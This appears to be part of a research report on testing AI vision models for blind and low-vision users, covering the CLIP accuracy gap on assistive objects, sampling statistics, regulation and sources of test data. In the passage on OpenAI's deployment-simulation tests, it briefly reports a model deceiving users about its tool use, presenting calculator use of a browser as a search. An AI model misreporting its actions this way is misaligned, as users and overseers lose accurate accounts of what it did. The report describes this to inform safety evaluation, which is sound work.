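| Disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% | 86.2% | 54.5% |
| Gap (points) | 17.1 | 25.1 | 2.1 | 14.6 |

Massiceti and colleagues looked for a cause in the captions of three large training datasets. They searched for 222 names of disability objects and 312 names of ordinary objects. On average, the name of a disability object appeared 16 to 17 times less often than the name of an ordinary one.

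The shortage is much worse than that ratio suggests. In the LAION-400M collection, which has about 400 million captions, 17,620 of the 18,326 mentions of disability objects belong to the group for glasses. The search terms for that group include "glass" and "frame", which also match tumblers and picture frames. Without that group, only 706 mentions remain, and 434 of those are for dog leads. Guide canes have 21 mentions, braille readers 4 and liquid level sensors 1. The absolute counts may be unreliable, since the word "black" reportedly has only 87,366 mentions in the same collection. The team may have counted distinct phrases rather than every occurrence.

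The wording of the labels had a similar effect. CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate when the label gave an object's colour ("yellow mug") than when it gave the material ("plastic cup"). Blind people often describe things by touch, but the training captions mention colours about four times as often as materials.

Using the five example pictures recovered much of the lost accuracy. The method averages the image embeddings of the five examples and assigns a new photograph to the nearest average, without using any text. Accuracy on disability objects filmed alone rose from 41.8% to 86.2%, so CLIP's image encoder could tell these objects apart quite well, and the problem was mainly in connecting them to their names.

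In cluttered scenes, a gap of 14.6 points remained, and even 40 examples did not remove it. Providing examples worked best for models trained on at least a billion pairs. Descriptions written by GPT-4 helped less, reducing the gap for objects filmed alone to between 7 and 9 points.

Flaws in the pictures also reduced accuracy. Massiceti and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each flaw with the others held constant. On VizWiz-Classification, obstruction lowered the chance of a correct answer by 14 percentage points, rotation by 8, bad lighting by 8 and blur by 1. On ORBIT, blur lowered it by 11 points and bad lighting by 23. The effect of a flaw evidently depends on the collection, so one set of estimates won't apply to every product.

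These weaknesses also appeared in software that used CLIP. In the team's test of the image generator DALL-E 2, 74 of 80 pictures of ordinary objects were correct, compared with 18 of 80 pictures of disability objects. A request for a guide cane, for example, produced walking sticks.

### Whether larger models and more data close the gap

Each study provides some evidence that larger models or more training data help. The CLIP variant with the smallest overall gap was also the largest model, and nine of the ten classifiers trained on extra data were above the trend line through Bafghi and Gurari's published scores. Bafghi and Gurari state that all ten were above it, but one was about 2.6 points below. The most accurate model in their study, VOLO, was 8.6 points above the line without any extra data, so network design can matter at least as much as extra data.

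Taori and colleagues found that training on more data was the only approach that helped across several natural distribution shifts, but only a little. In the best case, the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. One model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data showed no improvement.

Measuring robustness as accuracy above what a standard test score predicts can exaggerate a model's advantage. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on captioned Flickr pictures. The Flickr models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the test was made from the Flickr data. A model scores lower on a standard test that doesn't match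 its training data, so its predicted accuracy is lower and easier to exceed. When Shi and colleagues based the prediction on both tests together, much of CLIP's apparent advantage disappeared.

For disability objects, more data did not close the gap at all. Massiceti and colleagues found that larger training sets raised accuracy on both kinds of object but left the difference between them roughly constant. A result by Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, offers an explanation. Across 34 models, they found that performance on a concept rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. If $f_c$ is the number of training examples of concept $c$, then

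$$\text{accuracy}(c) \approx \alpha + \gamma \log f_c$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Suppose a developer collects $k$ times as much data with the same mix of subjects. Every concept gains $\gamma \log k$, so the difference between mugs and white canes is still $\gamma \log (f_{\text{mug}} / f_{\text{cane}})$. More of the same data improves recognition of the cane without letting it catch up.

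This cannot continue forever, because accuracy on common objects eventually levels off. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they increased the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs. The error rate on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%, while on a harder task, guessing where in the world a photograph of a household came from, it fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. They did not test BLV people's pictures, but the result suggests that accuracy on rare subjects may start to catch up at very large scale. They also found that the usual filters for "high-quality" pairs reduced cultural diversity, and such filters might remove other rare material. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) still listed assistive objects among the weaknesses of twelve newer models.

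Differences in labels, rather than in scale or photography, may explain some of the gap in the CLIP study. COCO has 80 broad categories with clean names. The ORBIT labels came from the people who filmed the objects, and the published list includes "my braille displat", "white mobility came" and "my tilly hat upside down". The zero-shot test used these raw labels, so misspellings may have lowered CLIP's accuracy. The method with five example pictures uses no labels, and part of its success could come from avoiding bad ones. An evaluator could easily check this by correcting the labels and rerunning the test.

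## Choosing which groups to test and how many inputs to take from each

Standard test scores and artificially damaged pictures are both poor guides to a system's accuracy on blind people's photographs, so an evaluator who wants to know how well a system serves a group has to test it on that group's inputs. The evaluator should also settle the plan before seeing any results, because anyone who has seen the scores can pick groups and a pass mark that let the system pass.

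### Who will use the system

Planning starts with a written statement of who will use the system, where, and for what. In its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, asks manufacturers to describe the intended users, their training and the setting, and to count people who install or maintain the device as users too. The statement should be specific enough for an evaluator to decide which inputs to look for. For an app that reads product labels, "adults who photograph groceries and medicines at home, including people who cannot see the screen" is specific enough, while "members of the public" is too vague.

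The next step is to list the groups whose inputs differ from the majority's or to whom errors would do more harm. Blind users of a label-reading app meet both criteria. People with food allergies may take ordinary photographs, but a wrong answer about tinned fruit can do them far more harm. For an app that takes typed questions, the list might include people with dyslexia and people writing in a second language. Some broad groups need splitting. "Blind and low-vision", for example, covers people with no sight and people who can check a bright screen from close up, and the two may well take different photographs.

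### Dividing the test by people or by input property

The evaluator can then divide the test by people, recruiting members of each group and reporting a score for each group. The evaluator can instead divide it by input property, sorting the inputs by blur, rotation or spelling, regardless of who produced them.

The reasons for testing by image property are mostly practical. Properties are easy to annotate, and the VizWiz photographs already have these annotations. A result for one property can apply to several groups. If a model fails on rotated product labels, this affects blind users and anyone else who photographs a tin lying on its side. The result also gives the developer something specific to fix. The evaluator doesn't have to record who is disabled, which is sensitive information under European data-protection law. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July 2026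 amendment to the AI Act extended the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias.

Sampling people can reveal differences that nobody thought to list. An evaluator who had tested Bafghi and Gurari's classifiers only on sighted people's blurred and rotated pictures could have missed much of the drop in accuracy, since most of it occurred without any labelled flaw. Sorting by blur would not have revealed CLIP's trouble with white canes either. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) gives an example from medical images that combines both kinds of division. Few evaluators would have thought to list its subgroup of cases with support devices in which the patient also needed an interpreter. The model's accuracy for this subgroup was 89%, but it found only 37% of the positive cases.

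Properties also transfer less neatly than the argument for them suggests, since blur harmed CLIP's accuracy far more in one collection than in another.

An evaluator who recruits people and also labels their inputs can check how much of a gap the properties explain. Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighted scores for this purpose, alongside the ordinary scores by group. Suppose that 90% of the majority's photographs are sharp and 10% are blurred, and that a model gets 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones right. Its score for the majority is 92%. Suppose also that 60% of a blind group's photographs are blurred. If the share of blurred photographs were the only difference, the model's score for this group would be

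$$0.40 \times 95\% + 0.60 \times 65\% = 77\%$$

If the actual score is 70%, the share of blurred photographs explains 15 points of the 22-point gap between the groups, and the other 7 have some other cause. The blur in the group's photographs may be heavier, the objects in them may be less familiar, or the group may have a different idea of a correct answer. The evaluator has to look at the photographs and talk to the people who took them to find out which.

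If the budget covers only one kind of test, it makes sense to sample people first, since their inputs show which properties matter. Evaluators can then check each new version of the system with cheaper tests that use inputs chosen for those properties.

### How many inputs each group needs

A score from a sample differs from the system's true accuracy by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% margin, which for right-or-wrong answers is

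$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of independent inputs. If evaluators repeated a test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the ranges they calculated this way would contain the true accuracy. To find the sample size for a given margin, solve for $n$. For an accuracy of about 75% and a margin of 3 points,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 800$$

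Halving the margin of error takes four times as many inputs, so cutting it from 3 points to 1.5 raises the number needed from about 800 to about 3,200. This number doesn't depend on the group's share of users. For a 3-point margin, a group that makes up 1% of users needs the same 800 inputs as one that makes up half of them.

Comparing two groups takes about four times as many inputs as measuring one group to the same precision. If both have an accuracy near 75%, measuring the gap between them to within 3 points needs about 1,600 inputs from each, or 3,200 in total, because both scores contribute chance error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the same ratio for experiments, where testing whether an effect differs between groups needs about four times the sample needed to test the effect itself.

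The margin formula treats the inputs as a random sample of everything the group might send. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, explains why this matters by distinguishing benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Evaluators usually want generalized accuracy, and its margin is wider because a different set of questions could have given a different score.

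For the same reason, running the model several times on each photograph helps only up to a point. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly across questions, from 0 to 100%. Two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeated runs may still be worth doing if photographs are scarce and running the model is inexpensive.

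The formula is unreliable for small samples. If a model gets ten out of ten photographs right, $p(1-p)$ is zero, so the calculated margin is too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that even with 100 questions, ranges meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which uses a different formula for proportions and is included in standard software. For ten out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

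### Oversampling and reweighting

An evaluator who samples all users' inputs at random would need about 80,000 inputs to get 800 from a group that sends 1% of them. Oversampling avoids this by taking more inputs from the small group than its share. The table compares two ways to choose 1,600 inputs for testing the invented system from earlier, which is 98% accurate on the majority's inputs and 75% on the other 1%.

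| Design | Inputs from small group | Margin for small group | Margin for overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | About 16 | 21 points | 0.7 points |
| 800 from each group | 800 | 3 points | 1.0 point |

Oversampling makes the small group's score about seven times as precise and the overall score only slightly less so.

The plain average of the 1,600 results is now misleading, because the small group supplied half of them. It would be 86.5%, while the true overall accuracy is 97.77%. To correct this, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, borrow an old method from survey research, which gives each result a weight of one divided by its chance of selection:

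$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs in the population, $S$ is the sample, $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that input $i$ entered the sample.

Suppose the population is a million inputs, with 10,000 from the small group. Each of those has a chance of 800 in 10,000, so its weight is 12.5. For the 990,000 majority inputs, the weight is 1,237.5. If the model gets 600 of the small group's inputs and 784 of the majority's right, then

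$$\hat{A} = \frac{600 \times 12.5 + 784 \times 1{,}237.5}{1{,}000{,}000} = 97.77\%$$

The same method works for rare properties. Only 3.6% of VizWiz photographs have an obstruction, so a random sample would need about 22,000 photographs to include 800 with one. About 1,400 photographs are already labeled as having an obstruction, and an evaluator could draw the 800 directly from those.

Reweighting works only if the evaluator knows each input's chance of selection. Kawano and colleagues demonstrate this with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated every reply from a language model. They drew samples in which replies the user rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed the samples as if they were random. Drawing more replies shrank the calculated margin of error but left the error in the average rating about the same. User complaints have the same problem,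 since nobody knows how likely a given failure was to produce one.

### Several photographs from one person

Evaluators who have recruited a blind volunteer will naturally ask for more than one photograph. But the photographs will probably share a kitchen, a phone and a way of holding it, so they aren't independent. The usual measure of this is the within-person correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than different people's and 1 if they are identical. With $m$ photographs from each person, the effective sample size is

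$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2 and an average accuracy of 75%, a model that got one of a person's photographs right has an 80% chance of getting the next one right, compared with 60% if it got the first one wrong. With 12 photographs per person, the divisor is $1 + 11 \times 0.2 = 3.2$, so 800 photographs carry as much information as 250 independent ones. The table shows other ways to collect about 800 photographs with the same correlation and accuracy.

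| People | Photographs each | Effective sample size | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 3.0 points |
| 200 | 4 | 500 | 3.8 points |
| 67 | 12 | 251 | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 40 | 91 | 8.9 points |

More photographs from the same people soon stop helping. However many each person takes, the effective sample size stays below the number of people divided by $\rho$. For 67 people, the number who filmed objects for the ORBIT dataset, that limit is 335 if the correlation $\rho$ is 0.2. A margin of 3 points would take at least 160 people. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about medical studies, where taking many samples from each person cannot replace recruiting independent participants when the aim is to describe a population.

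The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and a pilot study should replace it. Miller's figures for language tests suggest that it is not extreme. MGSM asks each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Allowing for this clustering made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error roughly tripled. Miller advises evaluators to report the number of clusters next to the number of questions. For a test on blind people's photographs, that means stating how many people took them. Bowyer and colleagues add that when there are few clusters, even the corrected margins are too narrow, and they prefer Bayesian methods.

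### Rare failures

Some failures matter even if they are very rare, such as naming the wrong medicine. Suppose a test of $n$ independent inputs finds none. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of that result is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $f$ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

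By the rule of three, a system with no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence, or one wrong medicine in every hundred requests. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The rule applies separately to each group. If only three of the 300 trials came from blind users, the failure rate for blind users could be as high as 63%. This figure comes from the exact equation because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials. Taking several photographs from each person also weakens the result. If 25 people supplied 12 photographs each and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 300 trials would give about as much information as 94 independent trials, and the limit would be roughly 3%.

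### Setting the pass mark

Evaluators need to choose a pass mark and a way to handle chance error. Suppose a system needs 70% accuracy for a group, and a lenient evaluator passes any score of at least 70%. A system with a true accuracy of 68% would pass about 37% of the time with 100 test inputs but only 12% of the time with 800, so a developer with a weak system would benefit from a small test.

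A strict evaluator passes the system only if the whole 95% range is above 70%. With 800 inputs, the system must score about 73.1% to pass. A system with a true accuracy of 75% would do so about nine times in ten. With 100 inputs, the passing score rises to 79%, and the same system would pass about one time in five. The strict rule gives developers a reason to collect more inputs from small groups, and it seems the better choice where errors are dangerous.

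The evaluator also has to decide which scores determine whether a system passes. A rule based on the average score requires the least data collection because it needs only one large sample. It gives every input equal weight, which is defensible if errors harm everyone equally, but it can pass a system that fails on every input from a small group. The evaluator can instead weight errors by harm, though the decision then depends on the harm estimates.

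Pfohl and colleagues describe earlier work that judges a model by the score of its worst-served group. Requiring that score to reach a single pass mark is the same as setting that mark as a minimum for every group. The two rules differ when an evaluator compares versions of a system. Suppose one version scores 98% for the majority and 75% for a minority that makes up 1% of users, and another scores 90% and 76%. An evaluator who goes by the worst group's score would choose the second version, which is one point better for 1% of users and eight points worse for everyone else. If the rule is instead a minimum of 70% for every group, both versions pass and the evaluator can choose the first for its higher average.

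Noise is a more serious objection to the worst-group rule. If a system is 75% accurate on each of 20 groups and an evaluator tests 100 inputs from each, the lowest score will typically be about 67%, purely by chance. With 800 inputs from each group, it will be about 72%. An evaluator who looks for groups with unusually low scores also risks false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Statistical corrections can control this risk. *evalci* (2026), a software library for language-model tests, applies one across all the comparisons, including those that a user might prefer not to report, and also calculates clustered errors and sample sizes.

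With a separate minimum for each group, the evaluator can require higher accuracy where errors do more harm. The evaluator can also allow for photographs that contain less information by basing the minimum on what people can read from the same pictures. The strict version needs no correction for the number of groups, because a system that is below the minimum for one group can pass only if its score for that group is high by chance. But good systems often fail. If a system's true accuracy is 75% for all 20 groups and the minimum is 70%, it would pass for every group only about 11% of the time, even with 800 inputs from each. With 1,500 from each, it would pass about 87% of the time, but the test would need 30,000 inputs.

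Some of that cost is for human graders, and Kawano and colleagues describe a way to reduce it. An automatic grader marks the answer to every input, people check a random sample, and the evaluator uses the sample to correct the automatic score. Suppose the automatic grader puts a group's accuracy at 80%, and the human checks show that 8% of all answers are wrong but marked right, while 2% are right but marked wrong. The corrected score is 74%. A margin of error of 3 points would take about 410 human checks, compared with about 820 without the automatic grader. The method doesn't reduce the work of collecting photographs, because the automatic grader still needs a large set to mark.

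Another objection is that groups can be subdivided endlessly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and taking 800 inputs from each would require more than 800,000. Testing only broad groups is risky too, because errors within a group can cancel out. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) says that when AI models stand in for survey respondents, the simulated sample can match the population's average and be wrong about every subgroup. It also says that thirty human respondents are too few to support a strong claim about a subgroup in either direction. For a right-or-wrong score near 75%, thirty inputs give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

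The best approach is to set pass marks only for groups listed before testing, with a stated reason for each. Evaluators can still search other combinations for problems if they label the results as exploratory and test anything suspicious on new inputs. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical* (2026) takes this approach to disagreement between medical models. Its clearest adequately powered result was for a broad group of heart patients, and its estimates for smaller combinations were less certain. It treats such findings as reasons to investigate further, not as proof that a model is unsafe.

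Kawano and colleagues offer a statistical reply, which is to smooth the scores of small groups by drawing on the others. If $z$ is a group's own score and $r$ is the score that a model fitted to all the groups predicts for it, the smoothed estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \gamma z + (1-\gamma)r, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}$$

where $d$ is the sampling variance of the group's score and $\sigma^2$ measures how far groups' true scores usually lie from their predictions. Small groups have a large $d$, so their own results count for less. In tests on data where the true scores were known, smoothing gave more accurate estimates than using each group's results alone.

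An estimate that smooths a group's observed score toward its predicted score is a poor basis for a release decision. Suppose a system gets 8 of 20 inputs from a group right, the predicted score is 75%, and groups typically differ from their predictions by 5 points. The smoothed estimate is 69%, while the observed score is 40%. If the group is an exception, smoothing hides the failure the evaluator was looking for. A more defensible rule sets a minimum score for each listed group and uses the average only to choose among versions that pass.

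### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on representative data for high-risk systems, Article 10, but it does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products such as medical devices, Data Protection Report (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028. An app that reads tin labels for its owner would probably not count as high-risk, but software that assesses job applicants could.

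The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Where applicable, the data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups "in relation to whom" the system is to be used. Developers must look for gaps in the data and take account of the setting, including its behavioural characteristics, which could plausibly cover how people hold a camera. A combination of datasets can meet these requirements, so a developer could add blind people's photographs to a general test set.

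Article 10 gives no sample size, margin or minimum score. Future technical standards will set out how developers can comply, and Data Protection Report explains that following them will create a presumption of compliance. Until then, a developer could take "sufficiently representative" to mean only that the test set must match the user population, even if it then includes few photographs from blind people.

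NIST's guidance is voluntary and just as general. Its AI Risk Management Framework, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.2*, calls for evaluations with human subjects to be "representative of the relevant population". A companion document on generative AI, quoted in myctrl.tools' *MP-1.2-002*, extends this to benchmark data and calls for "diverse in-context user populations". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST published a draft framework in August 2026 to help organisations build evaluations around their own objectives.

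The FDA's draft guidance on AI medical devices is more specific. It recommends that validation data represent the intended patients and that manufacturers report confidence intervals. It also suggests separate results by patient characteristics, site and data-collection equipment, which divides the test both by people and by a source of input differences. Manufacturers may clean their training data, but they should process test data only in ways that match real use. For a photo app, that would rule out discarding blurred pictures from the test unless the app also rejects them. According to Mondaq, the draft also recommends writing a statistical plan in advance that covers the subgroups.

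The FDA has proposed quotas for testing pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Its *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) cites concerns that skin pigmentation can affect their accuracy. The agency's 2013 guidance called for at least 10 people, two of them with dark skin. MedTech Dive reports that the new draft recommends at least 150, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. With one right-or-wrong result per person, the minimum of 38 people per group would give a margin of about 14 points. Oximeters produce continuous readings, which carry more information than right-or-wrong results, so evaluators can't simply copy the quota for a test of photographs.

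*Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that people who commented on the draft asked the FDA to justify the larger sample. Both FDA documents are still drafts. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finalising the AI guidance a top priority for its 2027 fiscal year and put the oximeter guidance in the second tier.

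## Where to get the inputs

An evaluator who needs inputs from a particular group, such as 800 photographs from blind people, can recruit members of the group, draw on the logs of a product in use, alter ordinary inputs with software, or have a language model play the user.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited members of the group | Their own belongings, homes and camera handling | People who don't volunteer, and habits that instructions change | Pay, support and checking |
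| Logs of real use | What people wanted to know when no researcher was watching | People who never tried the product or gave up on it | Little per input, but access and privacy are difficult |
| Altered ordinary inputs | The effect of one known flaw | Unfamiliar objects, odd framing, different questions | Almost nothing |
| Simulated users | Whole conversations in any number | Much of how real people behave | Computing, and a comparison with real people |

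### Recruiting members of the group

Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) collected the *ORBIT* dataset to test software that learns to recognise a user's own keys or white cane from a few short videos. The collection is unusually well documented. The dataset has 3,822 videos of 486 objects from 77 blind and low-vision people. They are grouped into 67 "users" because the team merged contributors who had filmed only one object, so that every user had at least three.

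Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues (2021) describe the collection in *Disability-first Dataset Creation*. They chose video because an object is more likely to be in view at some point in a recording than in a single photograph. In the first phase, they asked each volunteer to film ten belongings eight times each on an iPhone or iPad. Six of the eight videos showed the object alone. The volunteer rested one hand beside the object as an anchor, held the phone close, drew it back to shoulder height, then turned the object and started again. The other two showed the object among at least five others.

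This was a lot of work for £50 in shopping vouchers. The team hoped for 100 volunteers and got 48. Another 64 people showed interest but dropped out, apparently 43 after receiving the instructions and 21 after installing the app. Only two volunteers filmed all ten objects completely. For the second phase, the team simplified the instructions and asked for seven videos of each of five objects. It offered £25, at first as a donation to charity, but several volunteers complained that they wanted the money themselves. The goal for this phase was 125 contributors, and 52 took part. Microsoft's *Where's my stuff?*, an early announcement of the project, had mentioned about 1,000. A researcher needed about an hour to check 100 videos.

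The instructions made the videos more usable but probably less typical. In a pilot study, researchers visited eight people at home and found no blurry or badly lit objects in their videos, whereas 41% of VizWiz photographs are blurred. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that good phone cameras or "the influence of the researcher" may explain this. In the main collection, they deliberately required only that the object be visible at some point, but they still asked people to refilm some very dark videos. In the finished dataset, the object is in view about 95% of the time even in cluttered scenes.

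The team also dropped the filming technique that most resembles a search. Volunteers in the first phase made one video of each object by sweeping the phone across a scene, with the object off to one side. A recogniser was 27% accurate on these videos and 46% on those that started close to the object, mainly because the object is out of view for most of a sweep. Dropping the sweeps was reasonable for a training set, but a test without them makes the software look better than it is, because someone looking for lost keys has to sweep the phone across the room.

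Massiceti and colleagues found that CLIP was less accurate on cluttered scenes than on objects filmed alone, but the size of the drop gives only a rough idea of how much staging matters. Some of the drop must come from the other things in the scene, and volunteers had instructions for both kinds of video, so the full effect of instruction is unknown.

Volunteers for the newest collection of this kind received more guidance. *The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026) describes 587 videos of 76 objects, filmed by 12 people. The team rebuilt the app for Android, which over 90% of smartphone users in India have. The app used sound and vibration to help people keep the object in frame, and the team asked for new recordings if the framing or lighting was poor. Such videos are suitable for testing a product that gives the same help, but not for estimating how often unaided recordings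 fail.

An evaluator can measure the effect of instructions by first asking volunteers to photograph things they want to know about, without any advice, and keeping every attempt. The volunteers then get the advice and photograph the same things again. They may still be unrepresentative, because people who have given up on AI apps are harder to reach. Theodorou and colleagues were surprised that their first contributors seemed to be older, tech-savvy people who already used such apps.

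### Logs and the people who leave them

Logs avoid the influence of a researcher, and the VizWiz photographs are valuable for this reason. But people who give up on a failing product stop appearing in its logs. Suppose that a group makes up 2% of those who try a product, and that 80% of its members leave, compared with 20% of everyone else. If those who stay use the product equally often, the group's share of the later logs is

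$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.20}{0.02 \times 0.20 + 0.98 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.004}{0.788} \approx 0.5\%$$

A random sample of 1,000 logged inputs would contain about five from the group instead of 20. An evaluator who assumed that the logs represent the user population would conclude that the group hardly matters, even though its share of the logs is small because the product failed its members.

The evaluator could correct the group's share by giving its inputs more weight, but the people who stayed may be the ones the product serves best. Suppose the product is 90% accurate for half of the group and 60% accurate for the other half, for an average of 75%. If 65% of the well-served half and 95% of the badly served half leave, the group still loses 80% of its members overall, but seven well-served people remain for every badly served one. The group's accuracy in the logs is then about 86%, and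 weighting the group as a whole can't bring it back to 75%.

Sampling inputs from each person's first few days of use helps, because most of those who will quit are still there. It also helps to calculate the group's share of users from sign-ups. An evaluator can also use logs from a service where people answer the questions, as they did for VizWiz, because users whom AI has failed may still be using it. These methods all miss people who never tried either kind of service.

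AI companies have begun to build safety tests from their logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

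Across several GPT-5 releases, the method correctly predicted whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests made of deliberately difficult prompts predicted seven of the 13 correctly. For GPT-5.4, however, the method's estimates of how often the 20 behaviours would occur were not reliably better than assuming no change. Its worst error for that model was for a behaviour in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

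The sample leaves out several kinds of conversation that matter for blind users. Williams and colleagues excluded people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and all traffic from other companies' apps that use the model through its API. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with file attachments, which probably removes most uploaded photographs.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a group sends 0.5% of messages, a failure that affects only that group and occurs in one in 1,000 of its messages is at this limit. The replay also stops after one reply, so you can't tell from it whether a user would have recovered by sending a better photograph.

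Outside evaluators generally can't get such logs because the conversations are private. OpenAI tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat of how often each behaviour would occur were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the users in a public collection may include few members of the group in question.

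### Altering ordinary inputs

Software can blur, rotate or darken a photograph at almost no cost, and the evaluator already knows the correct answer for the original. The main advantage is control over what changes between images. If a model recognises a kettle in the original but not in the rotated copy, the rotation caused the error, whereas two different photographs of kettles could differ in many other ways.

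In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) used this kind of control to test 14 VLMs on greyscale photographs at eight levels of blur. Blur lowered the accuracy of all 14, and seven lost about as much accuracy as sighted people who saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second. Altered pictures can therefore show how much a model depends on a particular kind of detail, but the ImageNet-C comparison showed that they are a poor guide to accuracy for blind users.

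An alteration can also change the correct answer. If the software crops out half of a label, the brand name may no longer be legible, and the right response is then to ask for another picture. Someone has to check the altered copies before the evaluator scores answers to them, so this method takes more work than it seems to.

### Simulated users

Evaluators can also describe a person to a model and ask it to respond as that person would. In Chen's blur test, each of 14 models received the sharp photograph and a description of a person whose eyesight matched a given level of blur. The description had no effect on recognition in any of them. At the most severe level, people looking at the blurred photographs could only guess, but the models given the sharp photographs and the description still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly.

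Chen also compared models with 56 readers who have low vision. Each model received a reader's diagnosis, contrast sensitivity and letter-chart score, then copied sentences labelled with their print size until it responded as if it could not read them. Three leading models usually stopped at or near the size given by the letter chart. They did no better than a rule that copied the chart score, and they failed to reproduce the difficulty of readers with damage to the centre of the retina, who can often identify single letters but not read sentences of the same size. When a filter degraded the image, five of seven models came close to the group's average. For individual readers, the filter was one to two eye-chart lines less accurate than the rule.

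A test of a photo app needs pictures taken by the people who use it, and a language model cannot take them. It can write questions to go with photographs, and it can play the user in a typed conversation, which is the most common use of simulated users and the one with the best evidence.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight, using the same AI agent throughout. They scored how closely each simulator's conversations, results and ratings matched the people's, from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Simulators tended to give all their details at once and to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to object. Zhou and colleagues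 call this an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

Simulation can be least accurate for the people an evaluator most needs to test. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 online-shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often an agent had succeeded with a simulated user, from never to always. The gap between simulated and real success rates, averaged across the levels, was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

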